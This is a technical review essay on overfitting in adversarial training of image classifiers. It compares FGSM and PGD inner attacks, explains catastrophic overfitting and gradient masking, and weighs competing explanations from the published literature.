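# Overfitting to particular adversarial examples in adversarial training, and whether iterated inner attacks prevent it

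## What can adversarial training overfit to?

Adversarial training is a way of making a neural network resist adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that the model gets them wrong. Most of the research concerns image classifiers. An attacker shifts the pixels of a correctly classified photograph by amounts no person would notice, and the network then gives a wrong answer, often with high confidence. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted the pixels of a panda picture by roughly the smallest amount an 8-bit image file can record, and GoogLeNet, a leading classifier of the time, labelled the result a gibbon.

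Such tiny changes can matter because an image has so many pixels. Suppose one unit in the network computes a weighted sum of n inputs, where the weights have average magnitude m. An attacker who moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the sum by εmn. This shift grows with n, which is in the thousands even for a small image.

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the network during training and teaches it to label the attacked images correctly. The network trains only on the examples that one attack produced from one set of images, so it may learn to handle those and little else. Researchers call this overfitting, but they use the word for several different failures, and a fix for one may not fix the others.

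### The objective and the attack

Most later work follows the formulation that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, took from robust optimisation, the study of decisions that must hold up in the worst case:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

An input x and its correct label y are drawn together from D, the distribution of images the network will receive, and E is the average over D. The network f has weights θ. The loss L increases as the network's answer gets worse, and is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct label. The attacker changes the input by δ, which must belong to the perturbation set Δ of permitted changes. For each image, the inner part of the formula finds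 the permitted change that gives the highest loss, and the outer part finds the weights that minimize the average of these worst-case losses.

The usual perturbation set, the ℓ∞ ball ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, limits how much the perturbation δ can change any one pixel value. On CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, ε is normally 8/255, or eight brightness levels on a scale from 0 to 255. The main alternative, the ℓ2 ball, limits the Euclidean length of δ, so an attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little.

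Nobody has the whole distribution D, so in practice the developer minimises an average over n training images:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{\delta_i\in\Delta} L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Nobody can compute the maximum exactly either. An inner attack, a search for a change that raises the loss, stands in for it. The cheapest one in common use is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced:

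$$\delta = \varepsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x),y)\big)$$

The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel raises the loss. FGSM uses only these directions and moves every pixel the full distance ε. If the loss were linear across Δ, this single step would reach its maximum. The step also reaches the maximum for logistic regression, a simple linear classifier.

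Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and looks again after each one:

$$\delta^{t+1} = \Pi_\Delta\Big(\delta^{t} + \alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x+\delta^{t}),y)\big)\Big)$$

The step size is α, and t counts the steps. The projection Π moves any point outside Δ to the nearest point inside it, which for the ℓ∞ ball means clipping each pixel's change to the range from −ε to ε. The attack increases the loss, and is called "descent" because it descends on the negative of the loss. PGD-k means PGD with k steps. For their CIFAR-10 network, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of two brightness levels each, with ε set to eight levels. The steps add up to fourteen levels, so the search can reach the edge of the ball and then continue along it. They also started the attack from a random point in Δ instead of from the original image.

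One iteration of PGD training, in the order that Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, set it out, goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of images and labels from the training set.
2. Give each image a starting perturbation, zero or random.
3. Holding the weights fixed, apply the PGD formula k times.
4. Holding the perturbations fixed, compute the loss on the perturbed images and change the weights to lower it. This is the outer update.
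5. Discard the perturbations and draw the next batch.

Each time an image is reused in a later pass through the data, the attack starts over from a new random point and against the updated weights. Mądry and colleagues gave this as their reason for running only one PGD search per image per batch. Goodfellow and colleagues had already described their earlier FGSM version as continually updating its supply of adversarial examples against the current model. PGD makes training slower, since an iteration with PGD-10 computes eleven gradients, compared with one in ordinary training.

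### What an attack can and cannot measure

The loss, as a function of δ, has many separate peaks, and the gradient gives only the uphill direction at the current point. A search that follows it can therefore stop at a low peak and miss a higher one. No practical method avoids this for large networks. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust models, notes that deciding exactly which images are safe is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

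The loss an attack finds is never higher than the true maximum and is often lower. Training on the attack's output reduces this estimate, but the reduction can have two causes. The network may have become more robust throughout Δ, as intended, or the loss surface may have changed shape so that gradients no longer lead the attack to adversarial examples that still exist. The second case is called gradient masking. We can't distinguish the two cases from the training loss alone, and this causes most of the problems with overfitting to an attack.

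The same limit applies to testing. Researchers report robust accuracy as the share of inputs that a network still classifies correctly under a specific attack; robust error is the remaining share. Ideally, robust accuracy would be the share that the network classifies correctly under every change in Δ. When an attack fails on an image, another change in Δ might still cause a misclassification, so the reported figure can be higher than the ideal one but never lower. The figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which attack was used.

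Researchers often test robustness with PGD-10, an attack that takes ten gradient steps on each image, and count the images the network still classifies correctly. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) used it at ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10 in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. PGD-10 takes little compute, but it can overstate a network's robustness. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced PGD's failures mainly to its fixed step size, which can suit one network and not another, and to the cross-entropy loss. When a network puts nearly all its probability on the correct class, the gradient of this loss shrinks until the computer rounds it to zero, and the attack stops moving. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by a large constant is enough to cause this, without changing any of the network's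 decisions. On one published CIFAR-10 model with vanishing gradients, an improved PGD that still used cross-entropy left 79.67% of test images correctly classified, although the model's true accuracy under attack was at most 40.22%.

That lower figure came from AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks that Croce and Hein built as a remedy. Two of the four are versions of PGD that halve their step size when progress stalls. One keeps the cross-entropy loss, and the other aims in turn at each of nine wrong classes, using a loss that divides the lead of the correct class by the spread among the top scores. Rescaling the scores doesn't change this loss. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the decision. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and keeps those that help. It uses no gradients, so it is useful where gradients are misleading. An image counts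 as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds. The settings are the same for every model, so the choice of step size doesn't depend on the attacker's skill or the defender's optimism.

Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack, their combination of attacks, on 49 non-random models from published defence papers. Robust accuracy was lower than reported for all but one model, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13. They proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues exclude some kinds of model from their leaderboard, such as those with zero gradients or random outputs, because standard attacks can fail on them for reasons unrelated to robustness. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) cites complaints that AutoAttack's perturbations are easy to detect and that its results depend on image resolution. It is still widely used,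 and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) adopts it as a popular benchmark with fixed settings and varied attacks.

### Five things people call overfitting

In adversarial training, the network can fit something narrower than the developer wanted in three ways. It can overfit to the n training images, although the objective covers every image in D. It can overfit to the changes the attack returns, although the objective takes the worst change in Δ. It can also overfit to Δ itself, which is a convenient stand-in for the changes a real attacker might make.

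Adversarial training can overfit to stored perturbations. This can happen when a developer attacks a finished model once, adds the results to the training data and retrains. *Understanding Deep Learning defenses Against Adversarial Examples Through Visualizations* (2024) examines this setup and distinguishes "known" adversarial examples, made before the retraining, from "new" ones, made against the retrained model. The network may have learned the patterns in the known examples without becoming any harder to attack. The developer can check by rerunning the same attack on the same images against the new weights and comparing the error with the error on the stored examples. Standard PGD training avoids overfitting to stored perturbations because it discards its examples, but some methods reuse earlier perturbations in part. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in the survey *Adversarial Training*,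 describe methods that start the attack on an image from the perturbation that image received in the previous pass, so each example partly depends on the last.

A network can overfit to an attack method even when its training examples are fresh. FGSM, for example, moves each pixel of the original image up or down by exactly ε wherever the gradient is not zero, so it reaches the corners of the ℓ∞ ball and never the interior. Mądry and colleagues call its output "a very restricted set of adversarial examples". A network could learn to resist these examples and remain vulnerable everywhere else. A stronger attack on the same images, with the same Δ, can test for this. Wong and colleagues, for instance, tested their FGSM-trained networks with 50 steps of PGD from each of ten random starts. In the most dramatic form of the failure, called catastrophic overfitting, robustness to stronger attacks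 suddenly collapses while the network still resists the training attack. A different attack of similar strength can also serve as the test. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) trains detectors on examples from one of three attacks, PGD, FGSM and FPBA, and tests them on the others.

A stronger attack lowers robust accuracy on almost any network because it searches better, so a gap between accuracy under FGSM and under PGD does not by itself prove overfitting. The gap suggests overfitting if it widens during training, or if it is much larger than the gap on a comparable network trained another way. If a search without gradients succeeds where PGD fails, that points to gradient masking in particular.

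Adversarial training can overfit to the training images, which is the usual sense of overfitting in machine learning. To test for this, one runs the same attack, such as PGD-10, on training images and on images the network has never seen. Rice and colleagues use the term robust overfitting for cases where robust error rises on test images while it keeps falling on training images. Because the attack is the same on both sets, this does not by itself show that the attack was too narrow. A network could in principle train on the true worst-case loss for every training image and still do badly on new ones.

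Adversarial training can also overfit to the perturbation set Δ. When a network is trained against changes of at most 8/255 per pixel, nothing in the objective trains it to resist a change of 16/255, a rotation, or an ℓ2 perturbation that concentrates on a few pixels. A perfect inner attack would not help, since the objective contains no term for perturbations outside Δ. Researchers can test for this overfitting by attacking the network with a larger ε, another norm, or another kind of distortion. Mądry and colleagues ran checks at other values of ε and in ℓ2. The literature often groups these failures with failures inside Δ under "unseen attacks". *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness*, a survey by Bai, Luo and colleagues (2021), uses that heading for other norms, larger ε and different target models. This grouping obscures which remedy applies, because a better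 search can repair a failure inside Δ, while a failure outside it calls for a different Δ.

Finally, an adversarial example can overfit to the network it was made to attack. The attack searches for an input that increases that network's loss, so the example may exploit quirks of that network and fail on others. Researchers measure this by testing whether the same example also causes an error in a second network, which they call transfer. Goodfellow and colleagues tested transfer in both directions between an ordinary and an adversarially trained network. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) tested it on a larger scale, with 36 adversarially trained models. This matters for the other kinds of overfitting because people use transferred examples to test robustness. If a transferred example fails to cause an error, the target may be robust, or the example may be too closely tuned to its source network.

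### The two claims

One claim is that repeated attack steps prevent overfitting. *Multi-stage Optimization based Adversarial Training* (2021) periodically adds stages of multi-step examples to single-step training to prevent catastrophic overfitting. Mądry and colleagues made a broader conjecture, that no attack relying only on gradients of the loss with respect to the input will find much better local maxima of the loss than PGD does. A network robust to PGD would then be robust to all such attacks. The conjecture covers a fixed Δ and excludes attackers who use other information. PGD training takes more attack steps than FGSM training, but both make new examples at every update, so any success of PGD training could come from the extra steps, the new examples, or the combination.

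The opposing claim is that networks overfit to PGD examples as well. Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, argue that training with any one attack, including PGD, may lead to "overfitting on the attack pattern". They say random starts do not give PGD enough variety, because searches that begin at different points around an image probably end close together. They state explicitly that they mean other attacks under the same threat model, that is, within the same Δ. The two sides therefore disagree about the same thing on this point, and results from a stronger or different attack within Δ can count against one of them.

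Much of the other evidence in the dispute is less direct. Bai and colleagues, for example, use "overfitting" both for a network fitting PGD's strong adversarial examples too closely and for robust accuracy being far higher on training images than on test images. The gap between training and test accuracy supports the claim against PGD only if it arises because PGD's examples cover a narrow range, and comparing training and test error cannot show whether it does.

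## What goes wrong when the attack takes a single step?

FGSM training can produce a network that resists FGSM almost perfectly but does not resist stronger attacks. Mądry and colleagues found this when they trained a wide CIFAR-10 network in three ways, with ε at 8/255. The table gives the percentage of test images each version classified correctly.

| Trained on | Unmodified images | Under FGSM | Under PGD |
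|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified images | 95.2 | 32.7 | 3.5 |
| FGSM examples | 90.3 | 95.1 | 0.0 |
| PGD examples | 87.3 | 56.1 | 45.8 |

Under PGD, the FGSM-trained network did worse than the one with no adversarial training. It also did better on FGSM examples than on unmodified images, so FGSM's changes were helping it. These problems did not show in the training loss. The network's average loss on its FGSM examples was 0.0056, close to the 0.0037 that ordinary training reached on unmodified images.

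Mądry and colleagues blamed this failure on the narrow range of examples that FGSM produces. They thought the problem was limited to large ε, because with a small ε the loss is often nearly linear across the perturbation set, and FGSM then finds much the same examples as PGD. They called the failure label leaking, a term that had a more specific meaning in earlier work.

### A leaked label or a weakened attack

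Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained Inception v3, a Google image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. When they used FGSM for both training and testing, with ε set to eight brightness levels, the network classified 88.7% of attacked images correctly but only 76.6% of unmodified ones. FGSM computes its gradient from the correct label, so the perturbation depends on that label. They concluded that FGSM's perturbations are so simple and regular that the network can learn to recognise them and infer the label. They say an image's label has leaked if the network classifies the attacked image correctly when the attack uses the true label but misclassifies it when the attack does not.

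Kurakin and colleagues compared FGSM with a single-step attack that never uses the true label and instead moves the image towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. A network trained and tested with this attack scored 73.4% on attacked images and 77.3% on unmodified ones, so the attack no longer raised accuracy. The effect also vanished with iterative attacks, presumably because their output is harder to predict. They then checked the digit classifier of Goodfellow and colleagues and found that it had leaked 79 labels out of 10,000, too few to notice among its many errors.

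Label leaking can explain why accuracy rises under FGSM, but single-step training fails against stronger attacks even without it. A network trained with the label-free step classified only 3.0% of images correctly when the same attack took many steps, compared with 1.8% for an ordinary network.

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, offered a more general explanation, gradient masking. Training on single-step examples can reach a low loss without making the network robust, if the attack comes to find only weak examples:

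$$L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta_{\mathrm{FGSM}}),\,y\big)\;\ll\;\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

The left side is the loss that training minimizes, and the right side is the true maximum. A single gradient step works well only when the loss is roughly linear. Because the network's weights determine the shape of the loss, training can lower the left side by making the loss more curved near each image. Tramèr and colleagues compared this to reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on its formal objective in a way its designer didn't intend.

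One step of the label-free attack reached 19% of the loss that an iterative attack found on an ordinary Inception v3, but only 7% on the Inception v3 that Kurakin and colleagues had adversarially trained. The adversarially trained network's gradient was larger on average (0.17, compared with 0.10), but it pointed in a direction less useful for increasing the loss.

The single step caused errors on 26.6% of images at ε = 16 brightness levels. When Tramèr and colleagues moved each image slightly in a random direction before computing the gradient, the error rate rose to 64.8%. Two gradient steps without the random move reached only 58.3%. Very close to the image, therefore, a random direction was more useful to an attacker than the gradient.

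Perturbations computed on the ordinary Inception v3 caused errors on 39.2% of images in a separate, undefended network, Inception v4. Those computed on the adversarially trained network caused errors on 31.1%. Training had therefore made the attack itself weaker. If it had only taught the network to recognise these perturbations, they should have fooled Inception v4 as often as before. Leaked labels can't be the reason for the drop, because the attack didn't use them.

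### The sudden collapse

These experiments mostly examined finished networks, but Wong and colleagues tracked robustness during training and found that FGSM training can work for a while and then fail, which they named catastrophic overfitting. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, a network trained with plain FGSM finished with 85.18% accuracy on unmodified images and 0.00% under their 50-step PGD attack. When they stopped training before the collapse, robust accuracy was 38.86%, so the network had gained some real robustness from single-step examples before losing it.

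Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded the collapse in a ResNet-18, a medium-sized image network. Around epoch 23 (pass through the training images), accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% above the average loss under FGSM. FGSM was therefore a good approximation to the stronger attack for most of the run, until the sudden collapse.

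The jump in FGSM accuracy occurs on both training and test images. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, therefore describe the collapse as overfitting to the weaker attack rather than to the training data. They also produced a collapse with a one-step version of DeepFool, an attack that moves an image toward the nearest decision boundary, where the network's prediction changes.

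When FGSM training collapsed, a new decision boundary appeared along the direction of the attack. A small step in that direction could cause an error, while the full FGSM step went past the region of errors to a point the network classified correctly. When DeepFool training collapsed, the attack's perturbations had become too short to cause errors, and no such boundary appeared. An explanation based on the exact form of FGSM's perturbations may therefore not cover every single-step collapse.

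### Narrow examples or a curved loss

Wong and colleagues, much like Mądry and colleagues, attributed the collapse to the network overfitting to the corners of the ℓ∞ ball, the only places where plain FGSM puts its examples. Starting from a random point also gives examples inside the ball, and robust accuracy rose to 44.01%. Robust accuracy fell to 0.00% again when they doubled the step to 2ε, which forces every example to the edge of the ball.

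Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this explanation. They trained a network with PGD-10 but moved each finished perturbation to a corner of the ball before the outer update, so the examples had the same restricted form as FGSM's. The network reached 50.64% robust accuracy, compared with 50.48% for standard PGD training and 0.00% for FGSM. Training on corners did no harm as long as the attack found damaging ones. The experiment rules out the explanation that Wong and colleagues proposed, but not every explanation based on variety, because PGD may still choose a more varied set of corners than FGSM does.

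In their own explanation the trouble is that the loss stops being locally linear, which FGSM's single step relies on. To measure local linearity, Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared the gradient at each image with the gradient at a random nearby point:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,\eta}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x),y),\;\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x+\eta),y)\big)\Big]$$

Here η is a random point in the ball. This average, called the gradient alignment, is 1 when the two gradients always point the same way and close to 0 when they are unrelated. During the collapse it fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. In an untrained ResNet-18 it was about 0.85, which helps explain why FGSM training works at first.

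A random start helps, on this account, because it shortens the perturbation. Part of the gradient step often cancels the random move, and clipping removes some of the rest. For images with d pixel values and a step of size α, Andriushchenko and Flammarion proved that the average Euclidean length of the perturbation is at most

$$\sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon}+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}}$$

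and in high dimensions the average is close to this bound. Plain FGSM always has length ε√d. With the step that Wong and colleagues recommended, α = 1.25ε, the bound is about 0.89 of that, equivalent to moving every pixel by roughly 7/255 instead of 8/255. With α = 2ε the bound equals the full FGSM length, and that is the setting where Wong and colleagues saw the network collapse. Shorter perturbations are safer because a linear approximation is usually more accurate over a short distance.

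If the length of the perturbation is what matters, a shorter step should work without a random start. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained with plain FGSM but reduced the step to 7/255, and robust accuracy reached 45.35%, compared with 45.60% for FGSM with a random start and 36.35% for plain FGSM with the full step. Training was stopped early in all three cases. With a random start, the problem still occurs, but at a larger ε. The random start raised the largest workable ε on CIFAR-10 from 6/255 to 9/255, and at 10/255 robust accuracy was 0%.

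*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) gives another reason why a random start helps. Training with a random start still collapses occasionally, but it can find useful attack directions again and recover. One experiment in the paper removed the random start and ran PGD for a few batches whenever the network collapsed. The paper concludes that the ability to recover matters, not the randomness. A shorter perturbation might make collapses rarer and recovery easier, so both reasons could be right.

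Andriushchenko and Flammarion also found a collapse in a network small enough to inspect, with one convolutional layer and four filters. One filter turned into an edge detector that strongly amplified small pixel noise, and its weights kept growing. When they set this filter to zero, gradient alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they couldn't find particular filters responsible for the collapse.

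### Reading the label from the perturbation

A curved loss explains why FGSM stops finding harmful changes, but not why the changes it does find can help the network. *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2023) argues that the network learns to recognise information that its own weights and the label put into the perturbation. The paper calls this self-fitting.

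They tested it by giving FGSM the wrong labels. They took a collapsed network, assigned each image a random label, and computed the FGSM perturbation as if that label were correct:

$$x_{\mathrm{random}} = x+\varepsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x),\,y_{\mathrm{random}})\big)$$

They then counted how often the network predicted the random label. A network unaffected by the perturbation would predict it about 10% of the time, since CIFAR-10 has ten classes. A normal network should predict it less often, because FGSM pushes the prediction away from the label it is given. The collapsed network trained at ε = 16/255 predicted the random label for more than 90% of the images, and the one trained at 8/255 for about 40%. The label must have come from the perturbation, since the underlying image hadn't changed.

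He et al. also varied the length of the perturbation for a single image. Small steps lowered the probability of the label used to make the perturbation, as a normal attack would. Near the full step, the probability rose again, even when that label was wrong. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli had found a similar pattern: a small step along the attack direction caused errors, but the full step didn't.

To find where the network extracts this information, He and colleagues looked at the 64 channels of a ResNet-18's first layer, each of which applies its own filter to the image. They removed the channel whose output varied most. In a collapsed network at ε = 8/255, this lowered accuracy under FGSM from 99.3% to 13.0% but changed accuracy on unmodified images by only 0.4 percentage points. In a network that hadn't collapsed, the same removal lowered accuracy under FGSM by 2.6 points.

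This is good evidence that the collapsed network used that channel to recognise FGSM examples. But robust accuracy under PGD stayed near zero after the channel was removed, so something other than reading the label keeps the network vulnerable. Label reading and vulnerability are still connected during training. When He and colleagues removed the channel and continued training, the network regained robustness to PGD for some epochs before it collapsed again.

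*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) relates catastrophic overfitting to two ways of tampering with training data. In a backdoor attack, someone adds a pattern, called a trigger, to some of the training images so that the trained network gives a chosen answer whenever the trigger appears. In a related technique, someone adds patterns to every training image so that the network learns the patterns and little about the images, which makes the data useless for training. Zhao and colleagues regard catastrophic overfitting as a weak form of the same effect, in which the network's own gradients supply the triggers. Their account is more specific than self-fitting, which requires only that the perturbation reveal the label, because they add that part of the signal is common to all images in a class.

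To test this, they kept a running average of the FGSM perturbations for each class and penalised the network when new perturbations resembled that average. At ε = 16/255, ordinary single-step training with a random start ended with 0.00% accuracy under PGD-10, compared with 33.99% for training with the penalty. They take this as confirmation that the triggers exist, but the inference is weak because many penalties prevent the collapse, including some unrelated to class averages.

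One of their measurements also fits poorly with the idea of a shared trigger. Within a class, FGSM perturbations resembled one another less than PGD perturbations did, although the network's predictions on the FGSM examples were more uniform. If a common pattern exists, it must be a small part of the perturbation, and Zhao and colleagues accept that it can contribute little.

Their repair experiment is more informative. It borrows a common way to weaken a backdoor, which is to train the network further on clean data. Zhao and colleagues trained all the weights of newly collapsed networks on unmodified images for one epoch, then resumed single-step training. All three runs stayed stable to the end and finished with about 34% accuracy under PGD-10. When they retrained only the early layers, all three runs collapsed again. They also report that even successful repairs tend not to last. A network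 that has learned a removable shortcut would behave this way, whether the shortcut is a trigger shared by a class or a signal specific to each image.

### Why training doesn't undo the collapse

After the collapse, the network usually doesn't recover, even when the developer keeps training it on adversarial examples. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, looks for the reason in the network's weights. Pan trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at ε = 8/255 and tracked its accuracy under PGD-10 on validation images, which are held back from training. This accuracy fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single epoch.

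Pan then repeated the training and saved the weights much more often. Most of the fall happened within 75 batches. Between two checkpoints 100 batches apart, accuracy under PGD-10 dropped from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unmodified images rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the FGSM and PGD-10 perturbations fell from 0.82 to 0.00, so the two attacks were now moving the image in unrelated directions.

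Pan also kept a running average of the weights, written w̄, which changes more slowly than the current weights w. A network that used the averaged weights kept 44 to 46% accuracy under PGD-10 throughout the collapse. This let Pan examine the path between a robust network and a collapsed one:

$$w(a)=\bar w+a\,(w-\bar w),\qquad 0\le a\le 1$$

Pan measured the loss and the robustness at points along this path, rerunning the attack at each point, and repeated this for 12 pairs of checkpoints, six from before the collapse and six from after it. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level on every path. On the six paths from after the collapse, the network lost 69 to 77% of its robustness. Pan concludes that the training loss barely responds to the movement that destroys robustness, so it gives training almost no signal for reversing that movement.

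The loss may be less flat than the percentage suggests. Pan's training used label smoothing, which sets the target for the correct class below 100% and spreads the rest over the other classes. With the reported setting of 0.4, even a perfect network would have a loss of roughly 1.5, and one that gave every class the same probability would have 2.3. If the measured loss includes the smoothing, a change of 7.5% is between 0.11 and 0.17, a noticeable part of the 0.8 gap between the two. The path also starts from averaged weights, so it doesn't directly compare the network just before the collapse with the network just after it.

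Pan describes the collapse as the weights wandering along a flat direction, pushed by the randomness of training. Random wandering can't be the whole explanation under plain FGSM training. If it were, averaging the weights should cancel most of the movement, and resetting a collapsed network to its average should rescue it. The reset worked for a different single-step method that Pan designed for the purpose, but for plain FGSM it gave only 38.34% accuracy under AutoAttack, no better than using the averaged weights without the reset. Pan accepts that under plain FGSM the movement has a persistent direction and shifts the average too. The interpolation, which Pan measured on a network trained with plain FGSM, still shows a path on which the loss changes far less than robustness does.

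A weak attack can fail to reveal the collapse. After the collapse, Pan's network still classified 86% of images correctly under PGD-3, which took three steps of 2/255. Its accuracy under PGD-3 had risen while its accuracy under PGD-10 fell. Gradient masking can make such a short attack fail. A developer who monitored training with PGD-3 would have thought the network was becoming more robust.

### Testing the explanations against each other

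Most of these explanations can be true together, because they concern different parts of the process. The weights could change with little effect on the training loss until the loss around each image becomes sharply curved. FGSM would then stop finding harmful changes, and the network could learn to predict the label from the perturbations it still receives, for example from a trigger shared by all images in a class.

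The timing gives some support to this sequence, in which FGSM goes wrong first and label reading develops later. In Pan's runs, the cosine between the FGSM and PGD perturbations fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before robustness dropped. In He and colleagues' experiments, the share of random labels that the network reproduced kept rising in the epochs after the collapse. But the measurements come from different networks, and He and colleagues tested only once per epoch. Running the random-label test every few batches, on the same network used to measure gradient alignment and robustness, could settle the order.

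The findings about where the damage lies also conflict less than they seem to. He and colleagues could stop the network from recognizing FGSM examples by removing one channel. Pan took the 20% of weight tensors that had changed most and restored their earlier values, which raised accuracy under PGD-10 only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse. The shortcut may depend on a few channels while the loss of robustness is spread across the network.

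Pan's account of what the perturbations contain after the collapse conflicts with that of He and colleagues. Pan says that FGSM no longer does anything, so the network in effect trains on clean images. If so, accuracy under FGSM should roughly match accuracy on unmodified images. He and colleagues measured 99.3% under FGSM and 75.9% on unmodified images, and the network of Mądry and colleagues also did better under FGSM. But Zhao and colleagues measured 76.6% under FGSM and 80.8% on unmodified images, using test images at ε = 16/255, so the comparison varies with the network and the training method.

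Their repair experiment counts against Pan on this point. An extra epoch of clean images made a collapsed network trainable again, but it should have made little difference if the network were already training on what amounts to clean images. However, they used a larger ε than Pan, and the label signal seems to be stronger at larger ε. Running the random-label test on Pan's own collapsed network would show whether the difference is real. A result near 10% would mean that the perturbations carry no usable label, while a much higher result would mean that they do.

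The claim of a shared trigger needs a different test. A researcher could add the perturbation made for one image, or a class's average perturbation, to an image from another class. If the network then predicts the class the perturbation came from, the signal works across images, as a trigger would. If a perturbation changes the prediction only for the image it was computed for, self-fitting could still be the right explanation, but the comparison to a backdoor would be much weaker.

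It is also unclear whether curvature causes the collapse or only accompanies it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion penalized poor gradient alignment and prevented the collapse at every ε they tried on CIFAR-10, up to 32/255, which suggests that curvature is a cause. But when Zhao and colleagues used the same kind of penalty at 16/255, all three runs collapsed. The two groups trained differently, and the penalty may not have kept alignment high in Zhao and colleagues' runs. A record of alignment during those runs would help show whether it did.

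Pan reports one failure that is harder to explain by a loss of local linearity. A run of the new single-step method without the reset ended with about 7.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, although the cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions on validation images was still 0.854. If the same happened on test images under plain FGSM training, a loss of local linearity could not explain every collapse.

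To test whether the weights drift into collapse at random or are driven there by the single-step objective, one could restart training many times from a checkpoint saved shortly before a collapse, shuffling the batches differently each time. If the drift is random, the weights should move in different directions and the runs should collapse at scattered times. If the weights move the same way in every run, something in the objective is driving them, as Tramèr and colleagues argued, even if the training loss barely changes along the way.

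## Why should an attack of several steps prevent this?

FGSM computes one gradient and uses it to move the full distance ε, so it doesn't account for how the loss changes along the way. An attack of several steps recomputes the gradient after each short move.

The case for such attacks has three premises. First, recomputing the gradient at each step lets the attack follow a curved loss surface. Second, the attack's end point varies with its random start and the network's current weights. Third, this variation leaves no single pattern that the network could learn as a cue for the label. The evidence about curvature is much better than the evidence about variety, and curvature alone may be enough to explain why the collapse doesn't happen.

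### A toy example

Take the straight line from an image to its FGSM example. Let t be the position on this line, with t = 0 at the image and t = 1 at the FGSM example, and suppose that the loss is

$$L(t)=0.3+9t(1-t)$$

The loss is 0.3 at both ends and peaks at 2.55 when t = 0.5. If this is the cross-entropy, the network gives the correct label a probability of about 74% at either end and 8% in the middle. With ten classes, some class always gets at least 10%, so the network must be wrong in the middle.

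FGSM uses the slope at t = 0, which is 9, and takes a full step to t = 1. If the loss were linear, it would be 9.3 there, but it is 0.3, the same as at t = 0. The network already does well on the example at t = 1, so training on it does little to remove the hump in the loss between the two points.

An attack with steps of 0.25 first reaches t = 0.25, where the loss is 1.99 and the slope is still positive. The next step reaches the peak at t = 0.5, where the slope is zero, so the attack stays there. The outer update then lowers the loss where it is highest.

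Short steps work better because the gradient gives an accurate estimate of the loss only near the point where it is computed. After a forward step of length s from any point on this curve, the loss is exactly 9s² below that estimate. The shortfall is 9 for a full step of length 1 and 0.56 for a step of 0.25.

Taking several steps is not enough by itself. Suppose the attack takes two steps of full size. The first goes to t = 1, where the slope is −9, so the second goes back to t = 0. The loss is 0.3 at both points, so using a second gradient has not made the attack stronger. Something similar can happen in a real network, as in Pan's experiment, where three steps of PGD failed to expose the collapse.

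Short steps can also miss a peak if the loss changes quickly enough. If the loss were 1.3 + sin(8πt), it would go through a full cycle in every quarter of the line. An attack that started at t = 0 with steps of 0.25 would find a loss of 1.3 every time and miss all the peaks of 2.3. A random start would help, since half of the possible starting points have a loss above 1.3, and so would shorter steps. An attack with more and shorter steps can therefore still miss harmful examples, but only if the loss varies over shorter distances.

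### The same shape in trained networks

Kim, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, attribute the collapse to this kind of gap. Single-step training uses only examples at the maximum distance from the original input and none in between, which they argue distorts the decision boundary and makes the loss highly curved.

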